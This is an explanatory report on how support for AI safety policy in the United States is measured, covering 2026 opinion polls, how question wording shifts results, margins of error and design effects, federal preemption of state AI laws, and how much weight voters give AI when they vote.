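# Measuring public and stakeholder support for AI safety policies: polls, lobbying, campaign money and coalitions

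## What support means and which outcomes it should predict

An AI safety policy is a rule meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It might require testing, published safety plans, incident reports or outside audits. People who want to know whether such rules will pass try to gauge support for them from opinion polls, lobbying disclosures, campaign spending, election results, ballot measures and lists of endorsers. Each of these is an indicator, meaning a recorded number or event that someone uses as evidence of support. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where disclosure law is detailed and where the November 2026 midterms were the first general election with large political groups funded by AI money.

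American polls in 2026 found majority support for AI regulation, but most congressional candidates backed by the industry network that wants light rules won. In the Harvard and Harris survey covered by MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters favoured putting AI under a bipartisan government agency. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that 61% of Georgia Republicans wanted the government to do more rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Leading the Future, a network funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state ones. According to a syndicated news report that NDTV Profit carried after the election, 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money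 from the AI company Anthropic and its staff, won with 10 of 17.

Meanwhile, Congress had passed no AI safety law. Several bills and drafts were circulating in early December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas should go into a final text. Instead, the country had a voluntary accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Donald Trump in September.

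Polls, win rates and the actions of Congress can lead to different conclusions about support for AI safety policies, partly because "support" means something different in each case. The polls alone would lead a reader to expect a law soon. Win rates alone might suggest that voters had sided with the industry, and the actions of Congress alone might suggest that nobody cared much either way.

### Four things that people call support

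Support can mean an opinion, the priority a person gives that opinion, a costly act, or an official's decision.

An opinion is the side someone takes when asked, and giving one requires no sacrifice. Priority, or salience, is how much the issue matters to that person when they vote or act. A sacrifice uses up something the person could have spent elsewhere, such as a vote, a donation, a lobbyist's fee or an evening at a council hearing. An official's decision uses public power and is the only one of the four that changes the rules.

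Suppose a nurse in Ohio tells a pollster that the government should test powerful AI models before companies release them. The nurse also says Congress should work on prices and health care first, and in November votes on those issues for a candidate who has never mentioned AI. The nurse's support for testing is sincere but doesn't affect the vote. This seems to be common. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive pollster Navigator Research, found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, while 21% placed AI among their top five issues.

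The sequence can also break down for companies, whose stated opinions may conflict with what they pay for. A chief executive may praise outside audits in an interview while the company pays dues to a trade association that lobbies against the bill requiring them. A stakeholder (an organised party with an interest in the rules, such as a company, a union or an advocacy group) may also spend money and not get the decision it wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and Donalds then came out for state AI rules that the network's funders oppose, as NDTV Profit reported.

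### What people are trying to forecast

Forecasts of whether AI rules "have support" are usually forecasts of one of six events, and a different group of people decides each.

- An election. Voters in one state or district choose a person, generally with many issues in mind at once.
- A ballot measure. Voters accept or reject a text, with no candidate in between.
- A committee vote. A small group of legislators votes on a bill that the committee's chair has chosen to bring up.
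- Passage. Both chambers of a legislature approve the same text.
- A signature or veto. One person decides. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group had asked for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
- Enforcement. Attorneys general, agencies and courts determine what a law does in practice, if it lasts long enough to do anything. Colorado enacted an AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts.

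A poll of likely voters is close to ideal evidence about a ballot measure, because pollsters can read the measure itself to the people deciding on it. The same poll has very little bearing on whether a committee chair from another state schedules a vote on a bill. A list of the bill's cosponsors helps predict what a committee will do, but not how a referendum will turn out.

Measuring a group's power to pass laws also takes different evidence from measuring its power to block them. A federal bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and an opponent needs to win at only one of those points. A group with a few dozen friendly members of Congress might therefore be well placed to stop or dilute a bill but nowhere near able to pass one of its own. The number of candidates it helped to elect would help predict whether it can block a bill, but would be almost no help in predicting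 whether it can pass one.

Within five months, an AI bill in Utah failed and its sponsor won an election. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. According to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February to oppose it, and it died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back. In June he beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. A forecaster who had only the committee vote would have expected the bill to pass, and one who knew only that it died might have expected trouble for Fiefia. His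 win doesn't show that voters supported the bill either, since the margin doesn't separate AI from their other concerns.

### How a bill becomes law in the United States

Both Congress and the 50 states can make AI law. Congress consists of a House of 435 members who serve two-year terms and a Senate with two members from each state who serve six-year terms. Candidates usually face voters first in a primary, where voters choose a party's nominee, and then in the November general election, where the nominees compete. In a safe seat, a district that one party is almost certain to win, the primary effectively decides the winner, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election.

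The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill usually moves through Congress. A member introduces the bill, and it goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair, always from the majority party, chooses which to take up. Members amend a chosen bill in a session called a markup, then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill at the end, so the harder decision has often been made in private before there is a committee vote to observe. In the House, the majority party's leaders then decide whether the bill reaches the floor.

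The Senate is slower by design. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that a senator who has the floor can generally speak for as long as they like, and that a simple majority cannot end the debate to pass the bill. Stalling a bill this way, or by other delaying tactics, is a filibuster. Ending one takes a cloture vote, which needs three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100. Opponents of most bills get two chances to filibuster, once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. Often the threat alone leads the majority leader to leave the bill off the schedule, or its supporters to accept changes they dislike. A bill can therefore fail or be cut back without a recorded vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January 2027, which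 leaves them short of 60 on their own.

Once both chambers have passed identical text, the president has 10 days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it rarely succeeds, so members tend to bargain with the president beforehand. A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress expires, and its supporters must reintroduce it, as the backers of 2026's AI bills will have to do if nothing passes before the new Congress convenes.

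State legislatures have a similar process, with committees and a governor who signs or vetoes bills, but most can pass a bill by simple majority. This is one reason the binding American rules on the most advanced AI have come from states. California's SB 53 requires developers of such systems to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York and Illinois have since copied it (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). The main constitutional dispute in AI policy is whether a federal law should override state laws like these.

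### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means federal action that overrides state law, in this case state AI laws. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes two forms. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing that states may not regulate some matter. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules leave no room for state ones or when the two conflict. The law firm Benesch concludes that executive orders and policy frameworks cannot preempt state law directly.

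How a federal law preempts state laws matters as much as whether it does. Duke University (2022) defines floor preemption as setting minimum requirements while leaving stricter state laws in place. Ceiling preemption stops states from going beyond the federal standard. Two people can therefore both favour "a federal AI law" and want opposite results, one hoping to add to California's rules and the other to cancel them.

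Those who want a single national rulebook argue mainly from cost. In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected to a patchwork of 50 regimes, which he said is hardest on start-ups. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made a similar case at a December 2026 panel that Keith covered. He said states may define AI products differently, and small firms may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. CCIA estimates the federal savings at about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

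Opponents answer that states act when Congress does not and can test different approaches. Fiefia, on the same panel, accepted federal control of catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which a common standard would more or less follow. Much of the disagreement is about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. Replacing them with a strong federal standard would reduce safety fairly little, but preemption with a weak standard or none at all would remove most existing rules.

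States have so far mostly kept their power to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt "state AI laws that impose undue burdens" (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*), but to spare state powers over fraud, child protection and the siting of data centers. Congress has not done so. The three most serious federal bills on advanced AI in early December would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and WilmerHale thinks broad preemption is unlikely in the next Congress. A bill without preemption would still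 need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Three tests for an indicator

Any indicator of support can go wrong in three separate ways, and each has its own test.

Validity is whether an indicator measures support at all, and if so, in which of the four senses. Leading the Future's count of 41 wins is accurate, but many came in safe seats, so it partly measures the network's skill at picking candidates who were going to win anyway. Because of the preemption dispute, a poll question or lobbying disclosure that mentions "federal AI legislation" may record support for more regulation or for less.

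A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give the same answer. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution interviewed 1,000 likely voters and reported a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. That margin covers the variation expected from questioning a sample instead of everyone, but not the differences that arise when another pollster words the question differently. A reliable measure can still be invalid. Two clerks who add up the same company's lobbying reports should reach the same total, but the total may not show which side of a bill the company was on.

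An indicator has predictive value if knowing it improves a forecast over the base rate, the frequency of the outcome in comparable cases. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, a base rate of about 12%. Predicting failure for every bill would have been right about 88% of the time, so 88% accuracy alone does not show that a method is useful. If bills with a favourable statewide poll passed 30% of the time, most would still fail, but the poll would improve the forecast because 30% is well above 12%. If they passed only 12% of the time, the poll would not improve the forecast, however accurately it measured opinion.

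That calculation depends heavily on which cases are treated as comparable. CCIA's count covers AI bills of every kind, and a bill imposing audits on the richest companies in the world may be harder to pass than one about deepfakes. An indicator can also forecast well without measuring support. For example, which party controls a committee may predict next year's markups better than any poll, though it is not evidence of what anyone thinks about AI.

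## What opinion polls measure, and how question wording moves the result

An opinion poll uses the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand people to estimate how millions would answer. The people a pollster reaches may differ from the rest, and pollsters have standard ways to limit that error and estimate its size. The wording of a question can also push people towards an answer, and on AI policy it has moved results much further than sampling error. In one 2026 poll, support for banning more powerful AI fell by 42 points when the same respondents compared it with a different alternative.

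### From 1,002 interviews to a national percentage

Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, and 80% chose protecting the public while 19% chose innovation. Beacon Research, a Democratic firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, ran the poll jointly from 15 to 18 May. They drew names at random from a national voter file; 744 respondents spoke to a live caller and 258 followed a texted link to an online form.

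Pollsters first decide whom the result should describe. A sample of all adults suits a question about the public mood. Registered voters are closer to the people who decide elections, and likely voters are closer still, though the pollster has to guess who will turn out. This choice can shift results on AI, because older people vote more and are warier of the technology. Fox News reported that 66% of its respondents under 30 put the public first, against 88% of those 65 and over.

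The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show a similar rise in support with age among 1,007 likely voters in June. A formal safety review before companies release the most advanced models was supported by 53% of people under 35 and 79% of people aged 65 or more. Replacing a tenth of the sample, all from the youngest group, with people from the oldest would raise total support by 2.6 points without anyone changing their mind.

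Poll results also depend on how the sample is chosen. In a probability sample, the pollster selects the respondents, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Fox used a voter file. The polling firm Ipsos recruits a standing panel by drawing home addresses, which reduces the bias that arises when people select themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). On an opt-in panel, people sign up themselves and the pollster picks from those who did. YouGov (2026) describes its own panel this way, and the AI Policy Institute also used online panels. These polls are quick and cheap, but a particular concern for AI questions is that people who choose to answer online surveys may use AI more than others of the same age and schooling.

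Pollsters try to correct for this afterwards. For a March poll by UMass Lowell (2026), YouGov interviewed 1,092 people, matched them to a model of the adult population on gender, age, race and education, and kept 1,000. Most polls of either type then weight the answers. If people without a degree make up 60% of the country but only 40% of the interviews, each of their answers counts for one and a half. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weights by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. The AI Policy Institute also weights by whether people passed attention checks. Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes, so if the graduates in a sample are keener on AI than graduates in general, weighting by education won't correct for that.

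The margin of error comes from a short formula. For a share *p* from *n* random interviews, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually publish it for *p* = 0.5. With Fox's 1,002 interviews:

- 0.25 divided by 1,002 is about 0.00025
- the square root of that is about 0.0158
- 1.96 times 0.0158 is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

If Fox repeated the poll many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 results would be within 3.1 points of the result of polling everyone in the voter file.

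This calculation counts every answer equally, but weighting counts some more than others. The result then depends more on the heavily weighted respondents, so it varies more from one sample to the next. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the design multiply the variance. If a third of the respondents count double and the rest count half, the design effect is 1.5. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of that, about 1.22, so Fox's 3.1 points become 3.8. The 1,002 interviews then carry as much information as 668 unweighted ones.

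Fox published a margin of 3 points, which matches the calculation for an unweighted sample. Other pollsters include the design effect in their margins. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a sample of 1,330 adults. AP-NORC published a margin of 2.9 points for 2,140 adults in September. An unweighted sample of that size would have a margin of 2.1, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. Comparing only the published margins would make Fox's sample seem nearly as precise as AP-NORC's, which is more than twice as large.

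Poll estimates are less precise for subgroups than for the full sample. AP-NORC put the margin of error in its May poll at 3.8 points for all 1,117 adults and 5.9 points for the 412 Republicans among them. In the Fox poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public first. With about 400 people in each party, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 5.5 points, or 6.7 with a design effect of 1.5, so the six-point gap might be only sampling error.

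### Seven questions from 2026

In 2026, different kinds of pollsters found Americans leaning towards caution on AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports AP-NORC's September results, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey from the same month. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (2026) reports another Reuters/Ipsos poll taken before the midterms.

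| Sponsor | Dates, 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters, random from voter file | AI regulation should prioritise "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or "promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public" | 80% public, 19% innovation |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters, online panels | Formal review of the most advanced models before release, or companies test their own and government steps in mainly after problems | 68% review, 20% light touch, 12% not sure |
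| CBS News and YouGov (CBS News) | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few want to stop it |
| Reuters and Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | More important for the US: safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safe, 23% ahead |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, probability panel | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% right |
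| Reuters and Ipsos (Reuters) | Six days to 5 October | Registered voters | Support for stricter government regulation | 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |
| Navigator Research | October | National | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |

The same public could easily produce both the 64% and the 80%, because the first measures a view about speed and the second a choice between two priorities. Neither measures how many people want a licensing agency. Even near-identical questions can produce different results. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll in May called AI's pace too fast, seven points above AP-NORC's 64% four months later. The panel, the exact wording or the month could explain the gap, and the two results don't show which.

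### What the question offers as the alternative

The AI Policy Institute's June poll shows wording effects most clearly, because the same 1,007 people answered several versions of nearly the same question. Offered a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems or no regulation, respondents preferred the ban, 63% to 17%. When the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety measures and security standards, they preferred the guardrails, 66% to 21%. A few questions earlier, 82% had agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to what the ban would do.

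So support for something like a ban was 82%, 63% or 21%, and a campaigner could quote any of the three accurately. The lowest is probably the most useful for forecasting, since a legislature considering a ban would also have milder bills before it. A poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove safety, which is consistent with the 63%. A CBS News poll that also let respondents choose a slowdown found very few who wanted a complete stop.

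The same thing happened with data centers. Support for keeping new ones out of respondents' communities was 57% when the alternative was no AI rules and 38% when it was data centers with AI guardrails.

Agree/disagree questions also push results up because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, especially on a subject they haven't thought about, and the format gives them no alternative to weigh it against. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the three agree/disagree items drew 82%, 84% and 86% support. Eight policy questions that gave arguments for both sides, including testing, whistleblower protection and shared international standards, drew between 55% and 71%. The agree/disagree statements were also easier to support (86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems), so the format doesn't explain the whole gap.

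Industry polls have the same weakness. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology trade group TechNet, includes 11 agree/disagree statements, nearly all in favour of national rules or against state ones. Between 60% and 71% of respondents agreed with each statement.

That poll also includes a proper wording experiment, which is rare in published AI polling. About half the sample saw a statement that individual states should not control the development of AI products for the whole country. The rest saw the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". Agreement was 64% for the general version and 60% for the one that named states, a difference within the margin of error for two groups of about 1,000. Disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, which is outside the margin. Naming the two states reduced support for the statement somewhat, but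 by far less than changing the alternative reduced support for the ban.

Leaving out a "not sure" option can raise the percentages for the other answers. Fox's interviewers didn't offer it and pressed people who wanted both answers to choose between them. Fewer than half a percent were recorded as "don't know". The AI Policy Institute did offer the option, and 12% chose it on the pre-release review question. If they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, the 68–20 result would have become 77–23. That would account for much of the apparent difference from Fox's 80–19, even though the questions concern different things.

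Navigator's respondents could ask for more regulation without giving anything up, but support barely drops when pollsters add a trade-off. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if it meant developing AI more slowly, and 80% agreed, 9% preferred speed and 11% were unsure. One explanation is that most people don't see slower AI as a loss. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. A trade-off question would be a harder test if it set safety rules against something the respondent would miss, such as a cheaper medicine or a job at a local data center.

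### China, preambles and low knowledge

Opponents of regulation raise competition with China more than any other drawback, and it moves some people. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), a news report on a May survey, describes a question that asked people to choose between safe, well-regulated AI "even if that means China develops faster" and beating China with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of other Trump voters chose safety. In Fox's poll the same month, 77% of Republicans put the public first when the stated drawback was slower innovation and the question didn't mention China. The lower support when China is mentioned suggests that Republican support is the most vulnerable to a campaign about the race, but the polls covered different groups and asked different questions, so they don't measure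 the effect of the word "China".

How well that campaign would work depends on what people already believe about the race, and many have no firm belief. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June which country was more advanced in AI, and 36% said China, 12% said the US, 18% said they were about equal, and 33% were not sure. In TechNet's November 2025 poll, 48% said the US was ahead and 25% said China. The polls were seven months apart, but Pew also offered "about equally advanced" as an answer and TechNet did not, so the difference doesn't show that confidence in the US collapsed. Pew also asked how important it was for the US to lead the world in AI, and 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not important at all.

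RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who were more familiar with AI applications were more likely to think American leadership vital, but no more or less worried about China leading. A seven-country study by the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulating it. Learning more about AI may strengthen support for both leadership and regulation, and people needn't see a contradiction between them. CBS News found that most Americans wanted to develop AI faster than China and also to slow down.

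The premise of a question can determine the answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, polled 750 Republican voters in May. It asked whether the government should be able to delay a new AI system if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat, and 81% said yes. The question assumed that the danger had already been established, but the hard part of any real law is who decides that a system is dangerous, on what evidence and with what appeal. Even a brief reason for a policy can affect support. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found 68% for regulating AI to protect public safety and 61% for regulating it to keep the economy stable.

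Most respondents have never read an AI bill, so they judge a policy by the wording of the question. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to correct for this. It gave 3,610 registered voters detailed briefings and arguments for and against each proposal, after experts from each side had checked the material. More than eight in ten Republicans and Democrats supported each of three proposals on AI-made deepfakes. Such results are better evidence of voters' considered views than quick answers to unfamiliar questions, but weaker evidence of what voters think now, because almost nobody outside the study has had the briefing.

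### Two sponsors, four days, two majorities

In November 2025, Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws, and groups on both sides paid for polls. TechNet, which wants a single national policy, polled 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that wants states to keep their powers, polled 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November and published the results in *National AI Toplines* (2025).

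After three questions about foreign rivals in AI, TechNet asked respondents to choose between "a single national development policy" and 50 states "mandating their own development policies", with no "unsure" option. The national policy won by 71% to 29%. After more than a dozen further items on the burden of state laws, China and the difficulties of start-ups, TechNet asked for the same choice again, introduced with the words "after learning more". The national policy then won by 75% to 25%.

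Demand Progress told its respondents about a bill in Congress that would prevent states from passing their own AI laws. Among them, 52% thought states should be allowed to make such laws, 35% thought they should not, and 12% were unsure. The preceding questions also leaned one way, covering whether people trust technology companies (70% did not) and whether those companies have too much influence over AI policy (78% thought so). A later question offered a choice between a national standard that states could not exceed and a federal minimum that they could. Respondents preferred the minimum, 53% to 34%. Only 1,529 people, about two-thirds of those who started, answered that question, which is a reason for caution, although the split was close to the earlier one.

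Both results can be true of the same public, because the questions were about different policies. The TechNet question didn't mention cancelling state laws, and 70% of the same respondents agreed that national standards can still let states address their own residents' concerns. Demand Progress's first question mentioned cancelling state laws but not what would replace them. Someone who wants strong national rules, and state rules until those are in place, would side with TechNet on one question and Demand Progress on the other.

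The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll offered three positions on state regulation of AI. Half the sample wanted states to be allowed to regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% wanted states to be allowed to set their own rules without that limit, and 16% thought states should not regulate AI at all. An opponent of preemption can add the first two groups and report that 70% want states to regulate now. A supporter can add the first and last groups and report that 66% think states should give way once there is a federal law. The three options still leave open whether states could go further than the federal law, which is the subject of the floor and ceiling dispute.

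Other opponents of preemption wrote questions that favored their side more. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* describes a YouGov survey from the same month about "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI. In that survey, 57% were opposed, 19% were in favor and 24% were unsure. Some of the 57% may have objected only to putting the provision in a defence bill. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's media group Common Sense Media, reports 70% opposition using a statement that included a reason to object, namely that blocking state laws could roll back protections for children online.

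These sponsors could influence their results without falsifying anything, because a sponsor chooses the question, what comes before it and which result goes in the headline. Sponsors can also choose how to use the results. An advocate quoted in the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), for example, used its results to call for AI legislation "now". The most useful findings may be those on which opposed sponsors agree. Demand Progress found 86% support for minimum national safety standards, and TechNet found 69% to 75% support for a national standard or policy of some kind. Americans appear to want national AI rules, but their answers about how strict those rules should be, and how much room they should leave the states, depend much more on who wrote the question.

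### A controlled experiment in seven countries

When polls from different sponsors disagree, there are always several possible explanations. An experiment rules out most of them by varying one feature of a proposal at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with 14,239 respondents, including at least 2,000 in each country. The samples met quotas for age, gender and education.

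The study used a conjoint experiment, in which each person saw pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and picked the one they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether they were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal. People made these choices for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading a balanced account of benefits and risks.

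Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. Since people always chose one of two proposals, those aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. This isn't directly comparable with Fox's 80–19. If each proposal's features came up independently, both proposals had the same aim in half of the pairs, so safety couldn't affect the choice. In the other half, the safety proposal would have won about 62% of the time. The rest of the gap is probably due to the two other features, which gave people other reasons to choose, and to some careless clicking, which pulls any forced choice towards 50%.

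The experiment is perhaps better than the Fox poll for forecasting how the safety label would affect support for a real proposal, which would have other parts to like or dislike. But the experiment used the word "safety" without specifying which tests or penalties it meant.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the effect was not statistically significant. British, German, American and Chinese respondents preferred governments to firms as regulators, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms. Germans and Britons favoured international over national rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The Fox poll also found Americans divided, with 51% wanting the US to coordinate AI rules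 with other countries and 49% wanting it to act alone.

British and German voters therefore want much the same from regulation as Americans, though their governments have chosen different policies. The EU has a binding AI Act and the United States has no comparable law, so public preference for safety can't by itself explain which countries regulate.

Left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people preferred, but social position did. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else, although they favoured government over company control more strongly. Legislators and their staff mostly come from that group, so a typical member of Congress may feel a little less urgency about safety than the people polled do.

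### What holds up, and the case of a specific bill

Americans' preference for caution on AI is about as well established as a polling result can be. Telephone polls, probability panels and opt-in panels all find it, as do polls for a conservative news channel, a progressive research group and a wire service. Few people take the opposite view: 8% think AI is developing too slowly, 12% want less regulation, 19% put innovation first and 23% would rather stay ahead than develop safely. The gaps between the two sides are too wide for any plausible design effect or weighting choice to close.

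Public concern about AI has also lasted. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 69% of respondents in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026 thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought it had done too little, in a sample from February and March. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity, roughly the same as in August 2025. Most shifts in opinion have been towards concern. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, and the share wanting more regulation in Navigator's polls rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. With about 1,000 interviews in each wave and a design effect of 1.5, sampling error could explain a change of up to roughly five points, so Navigator's rise is probably real but only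 slightly exceeds that margin.

Party gaps on AI policy are modest by American standards. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by 76 points on Trump's performance as president but by 12 points on pre-release review. In the other polls, the gap ranged from six points in Fox's to 22 points in AP-NORC's, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. On each of these AI questions, majorities of both parties took the same side.

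That agreement may not last once an issue becomes partisan. In Demand Progress's poll, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to make AI laws, a ten-point gap. The poll later described Republicans trying to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill and Democrats resisting. The gap was then 33 points on whether the ban belonged in the bill, and 53 points on whether Democrats should refuse to support the bill over it. The later questions were also about tactics rather than a principle, but naming the parties very likely contributed to the wider gaps. A forecaster who expects a bill to become a party-line contest should give less weight to the small gaps in the general polls.

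Polls are weakest at measuring support for a particular bill, which is what forecasters most want from them. The AI Policy Institute asked by name about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees of AI companies who report dangers. After being given a short case for and against it, 69% of respondents supported it and 14% opposed it. The next question was about an unnamed bill requiring safety tests before release, which 71% supported and 13% opposed. The bills would do quite different things, yet the results were almost identical. People were probably responding both times to a general idea that AI companies need watching.

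The same goes for the 78% who preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation. The phrase could cover California's disclosure law, a federal licensing system or a weak federal standard that overrides stronger state ones, and lawmakers who want any of these can quote the figure. A better question would state who the bill covers, what it costs, how it affects state laws and who enforces it, and would offer a rival bill as the alternative. Even then, a favourable answer wouldn't show whether the person cares enough about the issue for it to affect their vote.

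## Whether voters act on their opinions: issue priority, exit polls and ballot measures

Election forecasters need to measure how important an issue is to voters as well as what they think about it, but 2026 polls on the importance of AI got very different results. In one poll, 1% of voters put AI first among the issues for Congress, and in another, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Most of that gap comes from how the pollsters asked. Voters also decided an AI-related issue directly in 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and they went against the industry in 40 of them.

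### Four ways to measure priority

The simplest way to measure issue priority is to ask people to name an issue without suggesting any. The classic version asks for the most important problem facing the country. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted to hear their local congressional candidates talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, about half of it the cost of living. Government ethics and reform drew 9% and immigration 7%. AI was below 4%, the smallest share Pew listed. An open question is unlikely to overstate concern about an issue, because people can only name what is already on their minds. But it can understate concern, since most people have several concerns and can give only one.

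Pollsters can also offer a list of issues, and then the number that people may choose matters a lot. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts picked the one issue that Congress should make a top priority. In May, 1% picked AI, or about 15 people. In Navigator's October poll, where people could choose five issues, 21% included AI. Concern probably grew between the polls, which also reached different groups, but letting people choose five issues instead of one could account for much of the rise.

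A top-five share also has to be compared with the shares for other issues on the list. If a list has 20 issues and everyone picks five at random, each issue ends up in about 25% of the top fives, so 21% is hard to interpret on its own. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, report that Navigator asked 3,000 midterm voters for the five issues that most affected their vote for Congress. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 60%, followed by jobs and the economy with 39%. Health care, Social Security and Medicare, government corruption, and immigration each drew between 30% and 34%. AI was not among the six issues that *The Receipts* highlighted.

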